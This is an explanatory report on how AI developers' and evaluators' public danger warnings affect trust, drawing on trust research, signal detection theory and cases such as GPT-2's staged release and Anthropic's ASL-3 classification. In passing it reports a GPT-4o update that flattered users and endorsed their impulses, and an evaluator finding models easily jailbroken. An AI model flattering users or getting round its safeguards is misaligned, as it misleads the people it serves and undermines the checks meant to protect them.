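# How warnings about AI dangers affect public trust in the organisations that issue them

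## Warnings, trust and the four ways a warning can turn out

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, often tell the public that their models are dangerous or may soon become so. Outside evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, make similar statements about the models they test for dangerous capabilities. Here, a warning is any public statement by a developer or evaluator that an AI system is, may be or may become dangerous.

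An organisation that warns of danger may gain or lose trust by doing so, and the effect may depend on whether harm follows. Sellers normally have good reason to hide their products' faults, so one that volunteers them looks honest. But a company that describes its product as a possible catastrophe and keeps selling it also looks reckless or insincere. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem*, a November 2026 opinion piece by an openly pro-AI writer, blames Americans' distrust of the industry on the "apocalyptic messaging" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asks why the companies keep building if the dangers are grave. The piece cites a Gallup survey in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That figure doesn't support the charge, because it concerns businesses that use AI rather than the developers, and a single survey result cannot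 show what effect the warnings had.

There is little evidence about AI warnings in particular. Most research on how warnings change trust deals with other hazards, such as nuclear plants, medicines and food additives, and its findings may or may not apply to AI.

### Five kinds of AI warning

AI warnings reach the public in at least five forms:

- An executive's statement. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence declaration, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
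- A danger level declared in a model's safety report. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under "AI Safety Level 3", stricter than any level it had applied before, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.
- A withheld release. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text, and kept back the full version for fear of misuse.
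- An evaluator's report. On 20 May 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards.
- An employee's public resignation. On 17 May 2024 Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-head of the OpenAI team working on the control of future superhuman systems, wrote that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

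Executives' warnings have since entered political debate. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026. It mentions in passing that tech leaders had warned of the threat from AI and called for steps to slow it down, and that President Trump had called such warnings a "hoax".

The five forms of warning differ in what the issuer stands to lose. An executive risks little by making a statement, while a company that withholds a release loses sales. A resignation differs from the other forms because an individual issues it, and it affects the reputation of the organisation that person has left. The Claude Opus 4 case is an example of precautionary classification, in which a developer that cannot rule out a danger treats the model as dangerous without claiming to have shown that it is.

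### What trust in an organisation is

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness is based on expecting the other party to do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control them. The public's position towards AI developers fits this definition well. Hardly anyone can test how well a model can design pathogens, so most people have to take someone else's word for the danger and hope that someone contains it.

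Mayer and colleagues add that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it specifies what they are trusted to do. AI involves at least two jobs, telling the truth about the danger and keeping it in check. A developer has both, while an evaluator mostly has the first.

Whether relying on an evaluator counts as trust depends on the definition. Mayer and colleagues describe a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain. In their view he takes a risk on the weather but does not trust anyone, even though weather forecasts exist, because meteorologists supply data and do not control the rain. Eiser and White (2006), however, use a forecaster as their standard case of trust in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. A walker hears that there is a 5% chance of rain and leaves her umbrella at home. Her estimate of the risk depends on whether the forecaster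 can judge the weather and is willing to report it truthfully. They call this "role-based trust", because people place it in the role and the expertise behind it more than in the person.

The wider usage suits AI better. An evaluator that slants its report can hurt the people who rely on it, so they are vulnerable to the evaluator even though it controls nothing. A developer is in a stranger position because it helps create the dangers it warns about.

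### Four things that pass for trust

Ruth, a hypothetical survey respondent, reads a developer's warning that its next model may help terrorists build a biological weapon. She believes the warning, so she distrusts the developer for continuing to build the model despite knowing what it could do. Still, she finds the chief executive charming in interviews, and she drafts letters with the company's chatbot every day and has no complaints about it. She also writes to her senator asking for a law to slow AI development.

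Ruth believes in the danger, likes the company's public face, trusts its product and acts on its warning. She still does not trust the company to keep her safe. (She does take its word about the danger, so on the narrower job of telling the truth she trusts it a little. A confession is easier to believe than a boast.)

Real respondents show some of the same splits. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults that measured perceived AI risk, trust in AI companies and trust in AI technologies separately. The more danger people saw in AI, the less they trusted the companies, with a correlation of −0.39. Belief in the danger is therefore a poor indicator of trust in the developers who announce it, and if anything suggests less trust. The link is moderate, with perceived risk accounting for about 15% of the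 variation in company trust (the correlation squared). The data cannot show whether perceived risk lowered trust or the reverse, and none of these measures concerned warnings.

Liking a source is different from trusting it. In *Trust and Credibility in Risk Communication*, Renn and Levine review decades of persuasion experiments and list a source's likability separately from its credibility, which includes competence, impartiality and fairness. Survey answers can easily mix the two. When Eiser and White asked people how far they trusted various sources on the risks of mobile phones, friends and family scored high, although respondents on average thought they knew more about the risks than their peers did. Eiser and White suspect that people answered an easier question, whether they trust their friends in general. Answers to a poll about a famous founder could similarly reflect how much people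 like the founder.

Trust in AI products is the hardest of the four to separate from trust in AI companies. Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between the two, which still leaves more than half of the variation unshared. On scales from 1 to 7, average trust was 3.91 for the technologies and 3.34 for the companies. The headline of Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers? Even less trusted* (2026) gives the same order three years later. Some researchers merge the two. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a computer analysis of discussions on the forum site Reddit, sorts posts using a single definition of trust that covers both generative AI systems and the companies responsible for them. A post praising a chatbot therefore counts the same as a post praising its maker, and Ruth's opinion of the developer could not be separated from her opinion of its chatbot.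 Personal experience of AI also differs from judgement of its wider effects. In the October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally.

That leaves action. Mayer and colleagues distinguish the willingness to take a risk from the taking of it. In their model a person acts on trust only if the trust exceeds the risk that she sees in the situation, so the same level of trust can go with different behaviour. The reverse mistake, reading trust off behaviour, is just as easy. A pollster who took Ruth's letter to her senator as a vote of confidence in the developer would have her exactly wrong. Bullock and colleagues have figures on something close to this, support for government action. With other attitudes held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing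 AI down, and of 0.59 in support for bans on some advanced AI. An equal rise in company trust went with a fall of only 0.14 in support for slowing down and had no clear relation to support for bans. People who want to act on the danger are mostly people who believe in it, whatever they think of the companies. (Support in a survey is still a long way short of a letter to a senator.)

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

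Mayer and colleagues trace trust in a party to three perceived qualities:

- Ability is skill within a particular domain. A developer may be brilliant at training models and poor at securing them against theft, and people may trust it for the one task and not the other.
- Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". A developer shows benevolence, in the public's eyes, if it seems to care whether people come to harm even where care costs it money.
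- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable. Consistency between words and deeds is part of it, but consistency alone does not suffice: a firm that pursues profit at all costs, and does so without fail, has no integrity in this sense unless the observer shares its principle.

Judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Ruth may rate the developer's ability very high, since only a capable company could build something so dangerous, and its benevolence very low. She could argue either way about its integrity, because it told the truth about the model and then acted as if the truth did not matter.

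This is why reasoning alone cannot settle how a warning affects trust. One announcement can raise people's opinion of a developer's ability (it tests its models properly) and honesty while lowering their opinion of its benevolence. The net effect depends on how people weigh the three, and theorists differ somewhat on this. Mayer and colleagues hold that a perceived lack of any one quality can undermine trust, although some trust may survive a weakness. Renn and Levine, who divide trust in a risk communicator into competence, objectivity, fairness, consistency and faith in its good will, think that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If they are right, a source that cannot be disinterested may still win trust if it treats opposing views fairly and people believe in its good intentions. This matters for developers, who can hardly claim to be disinterested.

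Mayer and colleagues wrote about individuals who work together, and they caution that their propositions may not hold elsewhere. It is some reassurance that research on hazards separately arrived at nearly the same three qualities. Eiser and White cite other researchers' proposal that trust in risk communication depends on knowledge and expertise, care and concern, and openness and honesty. One of the workplace propositions seems especially relevant to AI companies. Mayer and colleagues suggest that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, whereas they learn about benevolence only through direct dealings. Most of the public has never dealt with an AI developer except through a chat window. If the proposition carries over, the match between a developer's warnings and its conduct should matter a lot to public trust, but nobody in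 this literature has tested the proposition on warnings about AI.

### Baseline and marginal trust

Eiser and White separate baseline trust, the general level of trust in a person or organisation, from marginal trust, the change in trust that new information produces. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), a one-question poll dated 13 November, measures baseline trust because its question is about trustworthiness "in general".

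Baseline trust differs widely between professions. In two British postal surveys, one about mobile phones and one about the redevelopment of old industrial land, Eiser and White asked people to rate various sources from 0 (no trust) to 6 (complete trust). People rated scientists and medics high and business and national government low. Baseline trust also depends on who is asked, since some people are readier than others to trust anyone.

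The distinction matters because trust can be low even after a warning has raised it. Suppose the public's trust in a developer is 2 out of 6, and a frank warning raises it to 2.5. Someone who looks only at the 2.5 could wrongly conclude that the warning reduced trust. Finding the marginal effect requires comparing trust before and after the warning, or comparing people who have heard it with similar people who have not.

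The baseline can also change. In one of Eiser and White's experiments, a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe. Participants' trust in that doctor fell considerably, and their trust in doctors in general fell by a smaller amount. If AI works the same way, one developer's error could also reduce trust in its competitors and the evaluators.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and all-clears

A warning's effect on trust may depend on whether it proves right. The standard way to sort the possibilities comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on perception. In one such experiment, a participant sits in a dark room and says whether a tiny light has come on. When the light is very dim, she is often unsure, because random firing of nerve cells can also make her see flickers. She can say yes or no, and the light is either on or off, so there are four possible outcomes,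 called hits, misses, false alarms and all-clears. Eiser and White apply the same scheme to hazard managers, the people and bodies responsible for judging, controlling or reporting a danger, and propose that the public keeps a rough tally of these outcomes.

The table uses an invented case. A developer must say whether its new model could help an untrained person to make a dangerous pathogen.

| | The model can give that help | The model cannot give that help |
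|---|---|---|
| The developer warns of the danger | Hit: the developer restricts access, and outside tests later confirm the ability | False alarm: the developer delays the release for six months, and outside tests later show that the model's instructions fail in the laboratory |
| The developer declares the model safe | Miss: the developer releases the model to everyone, and users obtain working instructions | All-clear: the developer releases the model to everyone, and outside tests later confirm that it lacks the ability |

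Two separate traits of the judge affect these outcomes. Discrimination ability is how well a judge tells dangerous cases from safe ones. Response bias is the tendency, when in doubt, to assume danger or to assume safety. A doctor who calls every lump cancer never misses a cancer, but she shows no discrimination ability, only an extreme response bias. How far a developer should lean towards warning depends on how much harm each kind of error does. People who see only the outcomes may interpret a cautious bias as incompetence or as good will. Eiser and White add a third trait, openness, which is the willingness to tell the public what happened, including any errors.

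Real AI cases fit the table less neatly. The UK institute's report on jailbreaks is a fairly clear hit, because the institute's own tests had demonstrated the weakness in safeguards that it warned about. OpenAI had a miss in April 2025, when it released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew the update within days and publicly admitted that it had missed the problem. GPT-2 comes close to a false alarm. In November 2019, nine months after the warning, OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But OpenAI had warned about what people might do with the model, and nine months without strong evidence of misuse does not prove that the fear was baseless.

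Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4 fits none of the four outcomes, because the company said only that it could not rule out the dangerous ability, not that the model had it. Even conclusive proof that the model was harmless would therefore not show that Anthropic had been wrong.

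## How to set the threshold for a warning

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter controls because it could not rule out that the model had a dangerous ability, which is a low standard of evidence. Whether it was too low depends on how common such dangers are, how well the tests detect them and how much harm each kind of error does. Signal detection theory combines these in a formula for the best threshold, the strength of evidence at which an organisation should warn. An organisation that uses the best threshold for a rare and very harmful danger will still be wrong most of the times it warns.

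The evidence in this section is mainly mathematical. The worked examples use invented numbers, and the real cases come from medicine, aviation and weather forecasting, where errors are easier to count than in AI.

### Two overlapping curves

Radar engineers did much of the early work on signal detection theory, and the psychologists David Green and John Swets applied it to human perception in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) extend it to any yes-or-no diagnosis that people make repeatedly, from cancer to cracks in aircraft wings. They attribute errors to ambiguous evidence and give the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10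 and 40 could come from either.

An AI developer faces the same problem. Suppose it gives every new model a test that produces a single score for how much the model could help an untrained person make a pathogen. The scores of harmless models vary with luck and the wording of the questions, and they form a bell curve. The scores of dangerous models form a second bell curve, higher up the scale, that overlaps the first.

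The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). It measures how well the test separates the two cases. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the test is useless, while at a d′ of 4 they barely overlap.

The threshold is a vertical line drawn across both curves, and the developer warns about every model that scores above it. The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that score above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless models that do. The false alarm rate can differ greatly from the share of warnings that prove false.

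Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Plotting one against the other at every threshold, with the hit rate on the vertical axis, gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the developer never warns, to the top right, where it always warns. A useless test produces a straight diagonal line between these corners, and the better the test, the more the curve bulges towards the top left.

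Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. If doctors follow up every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 5%, they might catch 80% of cancers and needlessly alarm 20% of healthy women. If they follow up at 2%, they might catch 95% and alarm 50%. The doctors' ability to tell women with cancer from healthy women, measured by d′, is almost the same in both cases (about 1.7 and 1.6), and only their threshold differs.

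People can mistake a change in the warning threshold for a change in forecasting skill. Glahn (2005) discusses what he calls a provocative analysis of American tornado warnings. It suggested that forecasters caught more tornadoes in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s, with slightly more false alarms, mainly because they had moved their threshold, while the quality of their forecasts stayed roughly constant. Likewise, an AI developer that starts to warn more often may have changed its threshold without learning anything new about its models.

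### The formula

A developer can find the best threshold by comparing the expected loss from warning with the expected loss from staying silent. Two quantities describe what the developer knows. The base rate, p, is the share of the models it tests that are dangerous. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times as often a dangerous model gets that score as a harmless one, which is the height of the upper curve at that score divided by the height of the lower curve.

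Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are p to (1 − p). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds of danger after the test = [p / (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

The developer then weighs the two possible errors. The cost of a false alarm is everything lost by warning about a harmless model instead of correctly clearing it, such as delay, lost sales and needless fear. The cost of a miss is everything lost by clearing a dangerous model instead of correctly warning about it. Warning is the better choice when the odds of danger, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule:

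warn when the likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Swets and colleagues present an equivalent formula and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954. The formula requires stronger evidence when the danger is rarer, and weaker evidence when a miss is worse compared with a false alarm. Criminal courts treat a false alarm as worse than a miss. Eiser and White observe that courts, by presuming innocence, accept misses (criminals who go free) to avoid false alarms (innocent people convicted).

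The best threshold can vary widely with the purpose of a test and the people tested, as early HIV blood tests show. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began to use the tests on people. Yet throwing away a pint of clean blood is a far less serious mistake than pursuing further tests on a healthy person. The infection rate also varied, from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Even if false positives and false negatives were equally serious, the likelihood ratio needed for a positive result would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

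### A good alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose that 2% of new models are dangerous (p = 0.02), that the test has a d′ of 2, and that a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The developer should warn when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(0.98 / 0.02) × (1 / 50) = 0.98

To turn this into a score, let x be the number of standard deviations by which a model scores above the average harmless one. If the two bell curves are equally wide, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(2x − 2), which equals 0.98 at x = 0.99. The threshold is therefore almost exactly halfway between the two averages. About 84% of dangerous models and 16% of harmless ones score above it.

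Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. The developer warns about 17 of the dangerous models and 158 of the harmless ones, so only about 10% of its 175 warnings are correct.

At the best threshold, warnings prevent roughly two-thirds of the harm that would occur without them, even though nine in ten are false and someone who looked only at the warnings would probably call this a terrible record. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 50, the total is 1,000 for a developer that never warns and so has 20 misses, 980 for one that warns about every model, and about 314 for one that uses the best threshold.

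The cause is the base rate. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of the harmless group still contains many more models than a large share of the dangerous group. Swets and colleagues describe an extreme case, an explosives detector for luggage that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered. It would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged 5% of other bags, but analysts expected 5 million false alarms for every bomb found. Swets and colleagues also cite workplace screening for HIV, where about 3 employees in 1,000 carried the virus. Even after positive results on both a screening test and a confirmatory test, six out of seven employees diagnosed as infected would not have the virus.

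Rarity alone doesn't make most warnings false, however. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the developer in the example should warn only when x reaches 2.95. About 69% of its warnings would then be true, but it would catch only 17% of the dangerous models. Catching most cases of something rare means accepting a high share of false warnings, so an organisation whose warnings nearly always come true may be warning too seldom. Accepting that many false warnings makes sense only if misses are much worse than false alarms.

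The blog worldspiritsockpuppet argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a needless alert, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. The blog applies this argument to AI, and its author worries that people who see real risks keep quiet because they expect to be allowed only one warning. The limit of 99 applies to the weakest warning worth giving, so the average warning should be more likely to be right. In the worked example, a model that scores exactly at the threshold has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, while the average for all models above it is 10%.

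### Counting lost trust as a cost

A false alarm may also damage trust, and people who trust an organisation less may ignore its next warning. Suppose this loss of trust doubles the harm from a false alarm, so that a miss is only 25 times as harmful. The required likelihood ratio rises to 1.96 and the threshold to x = 1.34. The hit rate falls to about 75% and the false-alarm rate to about 9%, and about 14% of warnings are true.

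The table compares this with other policies for the same 1,000 models. To make the totals comparable, it keeps the original costs, without lost trust, throughout. (The totals come from unrounded figures.)

| Policy | Dangerous models caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of warnings that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| Always warn | 20 | 980 | 2% | 980 |
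| Best threshold, d′ = 2 | 17 | 158 | 10% | 314 |
| Best threshold if lost trust doubles the cost of a false alarm, d′ = 2 | 15 | 89 | 14% | 342 |
| Threshold at which half of warnings are true, d′ = 2 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 695 |
| Best threshold with a better test, d′ = 3 | 19 | 66 | 22% | 132 |

Setting the threshold to allow for lost trust prevents 69 false alarms but misses two more dangerous models. Six out of seven warnings are still false. Brooks (2020), a meteorologist, notes the same pattern in forecasts of rare events, where changing the threshold strongly affects the hit rate but barely changes the share of warnings that are false. An organisation therefore gains little credibility by warning somewhat less often. If it required half of its warnings to be correct, it would miss 14 of the 20 dangerous models, and the total harm would more than double.

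Lost trust belongs in the calculation only if it harms the public. If people ignore a correct warning because an earlier one was false, they suffer harm, and the higher threshold is justified. If the organisation is only embarrassed, raising the threshold protects its reputation but increases the harm to the public from 314 to 342. A miss can destroy trust too. If lost trust doubled the harm from both false alarms and misses, their ratio would not change and neither would the threshold. Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on how people react to each kind of error, which only experiments can establish.

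Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, model how false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. They first estimate what the villagers in Aesop's fable stood to lose. Responding to a warning takes six people an hour each, which costs $60 at $10 an hour, and a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings might then be false. The villagers stopped responding after a couple of false alarms, so Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

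They then assume that fewer people act on warnings when the threshold is lower. In the simplest version, the share of people who act equals the probability at which the forecaster warns, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. If protective action is cheap, the best threshold is 58%. This is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather, which would be much too high if everyone acted on the warnings.

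Raising the threshold helps most when people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. If the loss is 100 times the cost of protection and high-probability forecasts are fairly common, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30%, the best level for such people, cuts expected costs by more than half. If confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, the saving is below 5%, because they act only on near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come. AI catastrophes may well resemble this second case. But Roulston and Smith chose their formula for public response because it was simple, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood.

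### Why better tests are the only way to reduce both errors

With a fixed test, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a test that moves the two curves further apart. In the table, raising d′ from 2 to 3 cuts misses from three to one and false alarms from 158 to 66. This improves the credibility of warnings more than doubling the weight given to a false alarm did, and it also catches more dangerous models.

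General radiologists achieved such a gain in a study that Swets and colleagues describe. They read breast X-rays in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of telling features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. Or they could have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%.

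Even with a superb test, though, most warnings could be false. At a d′ of 4, with the other assumptions unchanged, about 46% of warnings would be true. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) reports the same problem with automatic detectors, which often give mostly false warnings even when they are very sensitive and have strict thresholds.

### How well the theory fits AI

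The theory requires each model to be classed as either dangerous or safe, and AI models may not divide so neatly. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) tests 11 models and varies the score at which it counts their behaviour as risky. As the cut-off rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the rate of detected risk for one model, glm-5, falls from 48.2% to 2.9%. Rates for all 11 models decline smoothly, with no gap separating safe models from unsafe ones. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical paper, avoids the yes-or-no question by treating the chance of detection as varying with the level of danger being tested for, which means that a single hit rate cannot describe a test.

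Developers can set the threshold for a warning by defining a level of ability that counts as dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets that level at the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. It predicts that the level will change as AI advances and society adapts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on the level when they design a test, rather than debate it during the evaluation. Developers can follow both papers if they revise the level only between tests. If they changed it after seeing the results, no one could tell which warnings had been correct.

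Although there is no natural dividing line, a developer still faces a trade-off between errors wherever it draws one, and the advice to set thresholds by the harm each error does still applies. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* itself recommends adjusting the cut-off to the consequences of each error, and examining several cut-offs before an important decision. The exact percentages in the worked examples no longer hold, because a false alarm about a model just short of the dangerous level would do a different amount of harm from one about a model nowhere near it.

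Successive models are also not independent cases, because a developer's new model usually shares data and methods with the last one and often faces a similar test. If the test overrated the danger of the last model, it will probably overrate the next, so false alarms will come in runs. Long runs are common even when cases are independent. If 10% of warnings are true, ten independent warnings in a row will all prove false about a third of the time. A short run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that an organisation's tests are bad. The formula still applies to each decision, provided that the organisation updates p with what it learned from earlier models. More capable models may also be dangerous more often, in which case a false alarm about one model is weak evidence that its successor is safe.

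But nobody knows p. Doctors and weather forecasters can estimate a base rate from past catastrophes, and AI has no comparable record, so the best threshold is very uncertain. If d′ is 2 and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy catches 44% of dangerous models when p is 0.2% and 97% when p is 10%. The share of warnings that are true rises only from about 5% to about 20%. Most well-judged warnings would therefore be false anywhere in that range of p, although nobody could use the formula to pick a precise threshold.

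For such situations, Swets and colleagues mention the simpler goal of fixing the highest tolerable false alarm rate and catching as many cases as possible within it. At a d′ of 2, a limit of 10% allows a hit rate of about 76%. This avoids estimating p, but somebody still has to decide that 10% is tolerable. Swets and colleagues argue that any threshold implies some view of costs and benefits, and that stating the view openly at least exposes it to criticism. The worldspiritsockpuppet post instead proposes learning from experience by collecting and scoring people's predictions over time, but some AI warnings can't be scored because nobody can check the outcome.

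A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through delayed releases and lost sales, while the public bears most of the harm from a miss. Suppose the developer in the worked example feels only a tenth of the harm from a miss. A miss is then 5 times as bad for the developer as a false alarm, instead of 50 times, and the threshold that suits it best catches only 44% of dangerous models instead of 84%. Yet its warnings would look more reliable, since about 36% of them would be true.

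An outside evaluator could make the opposite error, warning too readily, if critics blame it for misses and it loses nothing when a release is delayed. Similarly, Swets and colleagues report that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high hit rate and set no limit on false alarms. The Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to switch off collision-warning devices because the devices badly distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. A developer, an evaluator and the public can all use the formula, but it will give each of them a different threshold.

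Roulston and Smith propose publishing probabilities, so that users can judge for themselves how much they have to lose and how many false alarms they will tolerate. A forecaster who issues a yes-or-no warning implicitly makes those judgements for them. An AI developer could similarly publish its estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous, and governments, customers and rivals could each decide how to respond. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier findings that people make better decisions with numerical risks than with a single best guess, though still not the best possible ones. The public may also mistake a low probability for a prediction that the event will happen. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy is an alarmist, although a 5% chance means no wolf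 on about 19 of every 20 such days.

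## When a warning counts as unnecessary

When no harm follows a warning, people tend to say that it turned out to be nothing. That can mean at least five different things:

- The danger never existed. A developer warns that its model can help novices to make pathogens, and the model cannot.
- The danger came later. The model in question does no harm, but a stronger successor does what the developer feared.
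- The warning averted the danger. People acted on it, and nothing happened because of their precautions.
- The warning claimed only that nobody could rule the danger out.
- Nobody can tell. The developer kept the model private, or the harm is of a kind that usually goes unnoticed.

In signal detection theory, a warning is a false alarm only if the danger never existed. When dangers are rare, even a well-set threshold for issuing warnings produces many false alarms. Critics can make an organisation's record look worse by counting all five situations as false alarms, and the organisation can make its record look better by explaining away real false alarms.

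The evidence here comes from three AI cases, one laboratory trial and the year 2000 computer problem. None of it measures trust directly.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why the company withheld the full GPT-2 model that February. OpenAI could imagine people using such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, abuse and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", although many people remember the announcement that way.

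OpenAI published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits. But several outside researchers reproduced the work in whole or in part during the year, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

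In November, OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. It mentioned some discussion of the model's potential for spam and phishing, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and produced synthetic propaganda for four ideologies, so the model could do some of what OpenAI feared. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

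Withholding the model probably averted little harm, at least after August, when anyone could download a nearly as convincing version. The claim that the danger came later has more support. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. In May 2024 it announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its much stronger later models, although it said the operations had gained little extra audience by using them.

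The 2019 announcement was close to a false alarm as a warning about GPT-2, and early as a warning about language models in general. OpenAI made both claims in the same document, so critics and defenders can each cite the one that suits them, though the critics have been louder. At the time the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Seven years later Anthropic released a version of Claude Mythos, a model it had first withheld, and Marcus cited GPT-2 in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as proof that "this routine is not even new".

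### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, on checks and repairs. Very little broke on 1 January 2000. Some systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for Down's syndrome risk.

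Engineers who did the repairs, such as the British software specialist Martyn Thomas, credit that work for how little went wrong. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin reply that countries and small businesses that prepared far less had hardly any more trouble.

A quiet New Year among those who made repairs is weak evidence for either side, because both expected it. Suppose someone initially thinks the danger was equally likely to be serious or exaggerated. She gives a quiet New Year a 90% chance if the danger was serious and engineers repaired the systems, and a 100% chance if it was exaggerated. After the quiet New Year, her probability that the danger was serious falls only from 50% to 47% under Bayes' rule.

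The countries that did little to prepare are much more informative. If she thinks they had only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year had the danger been serious, the fact that they had one lowers her probability of a serious danger further, from 47% to 15%. However, those countries may have depended less on computers, or bought software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone. If she raises the 20% to 60% for these reasons, her final probability is 35%. (All these numbers are invented.) The dispute is therefore mostly about how similar the unprepared countries were to the prepared ones. Both sides may be partly right, since the faults could have been real and some of the repairs still a waste of money.

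AI warnings raise the same problem. In the dark-room experiment, saying "yes" doesn't affect the light, but a developer that warns about a model usually adds safeguards as well. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have prevented it, so it is fairer to judge the warning by what the model can do without its safeguards than by whether anyone came to harm.

### OpenAI's "High" rating in biology

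On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It rated the model "High" in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, defines High as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past it.

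The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, although all beat the average human score of 40%. On ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who tried a version without the usual refusals thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

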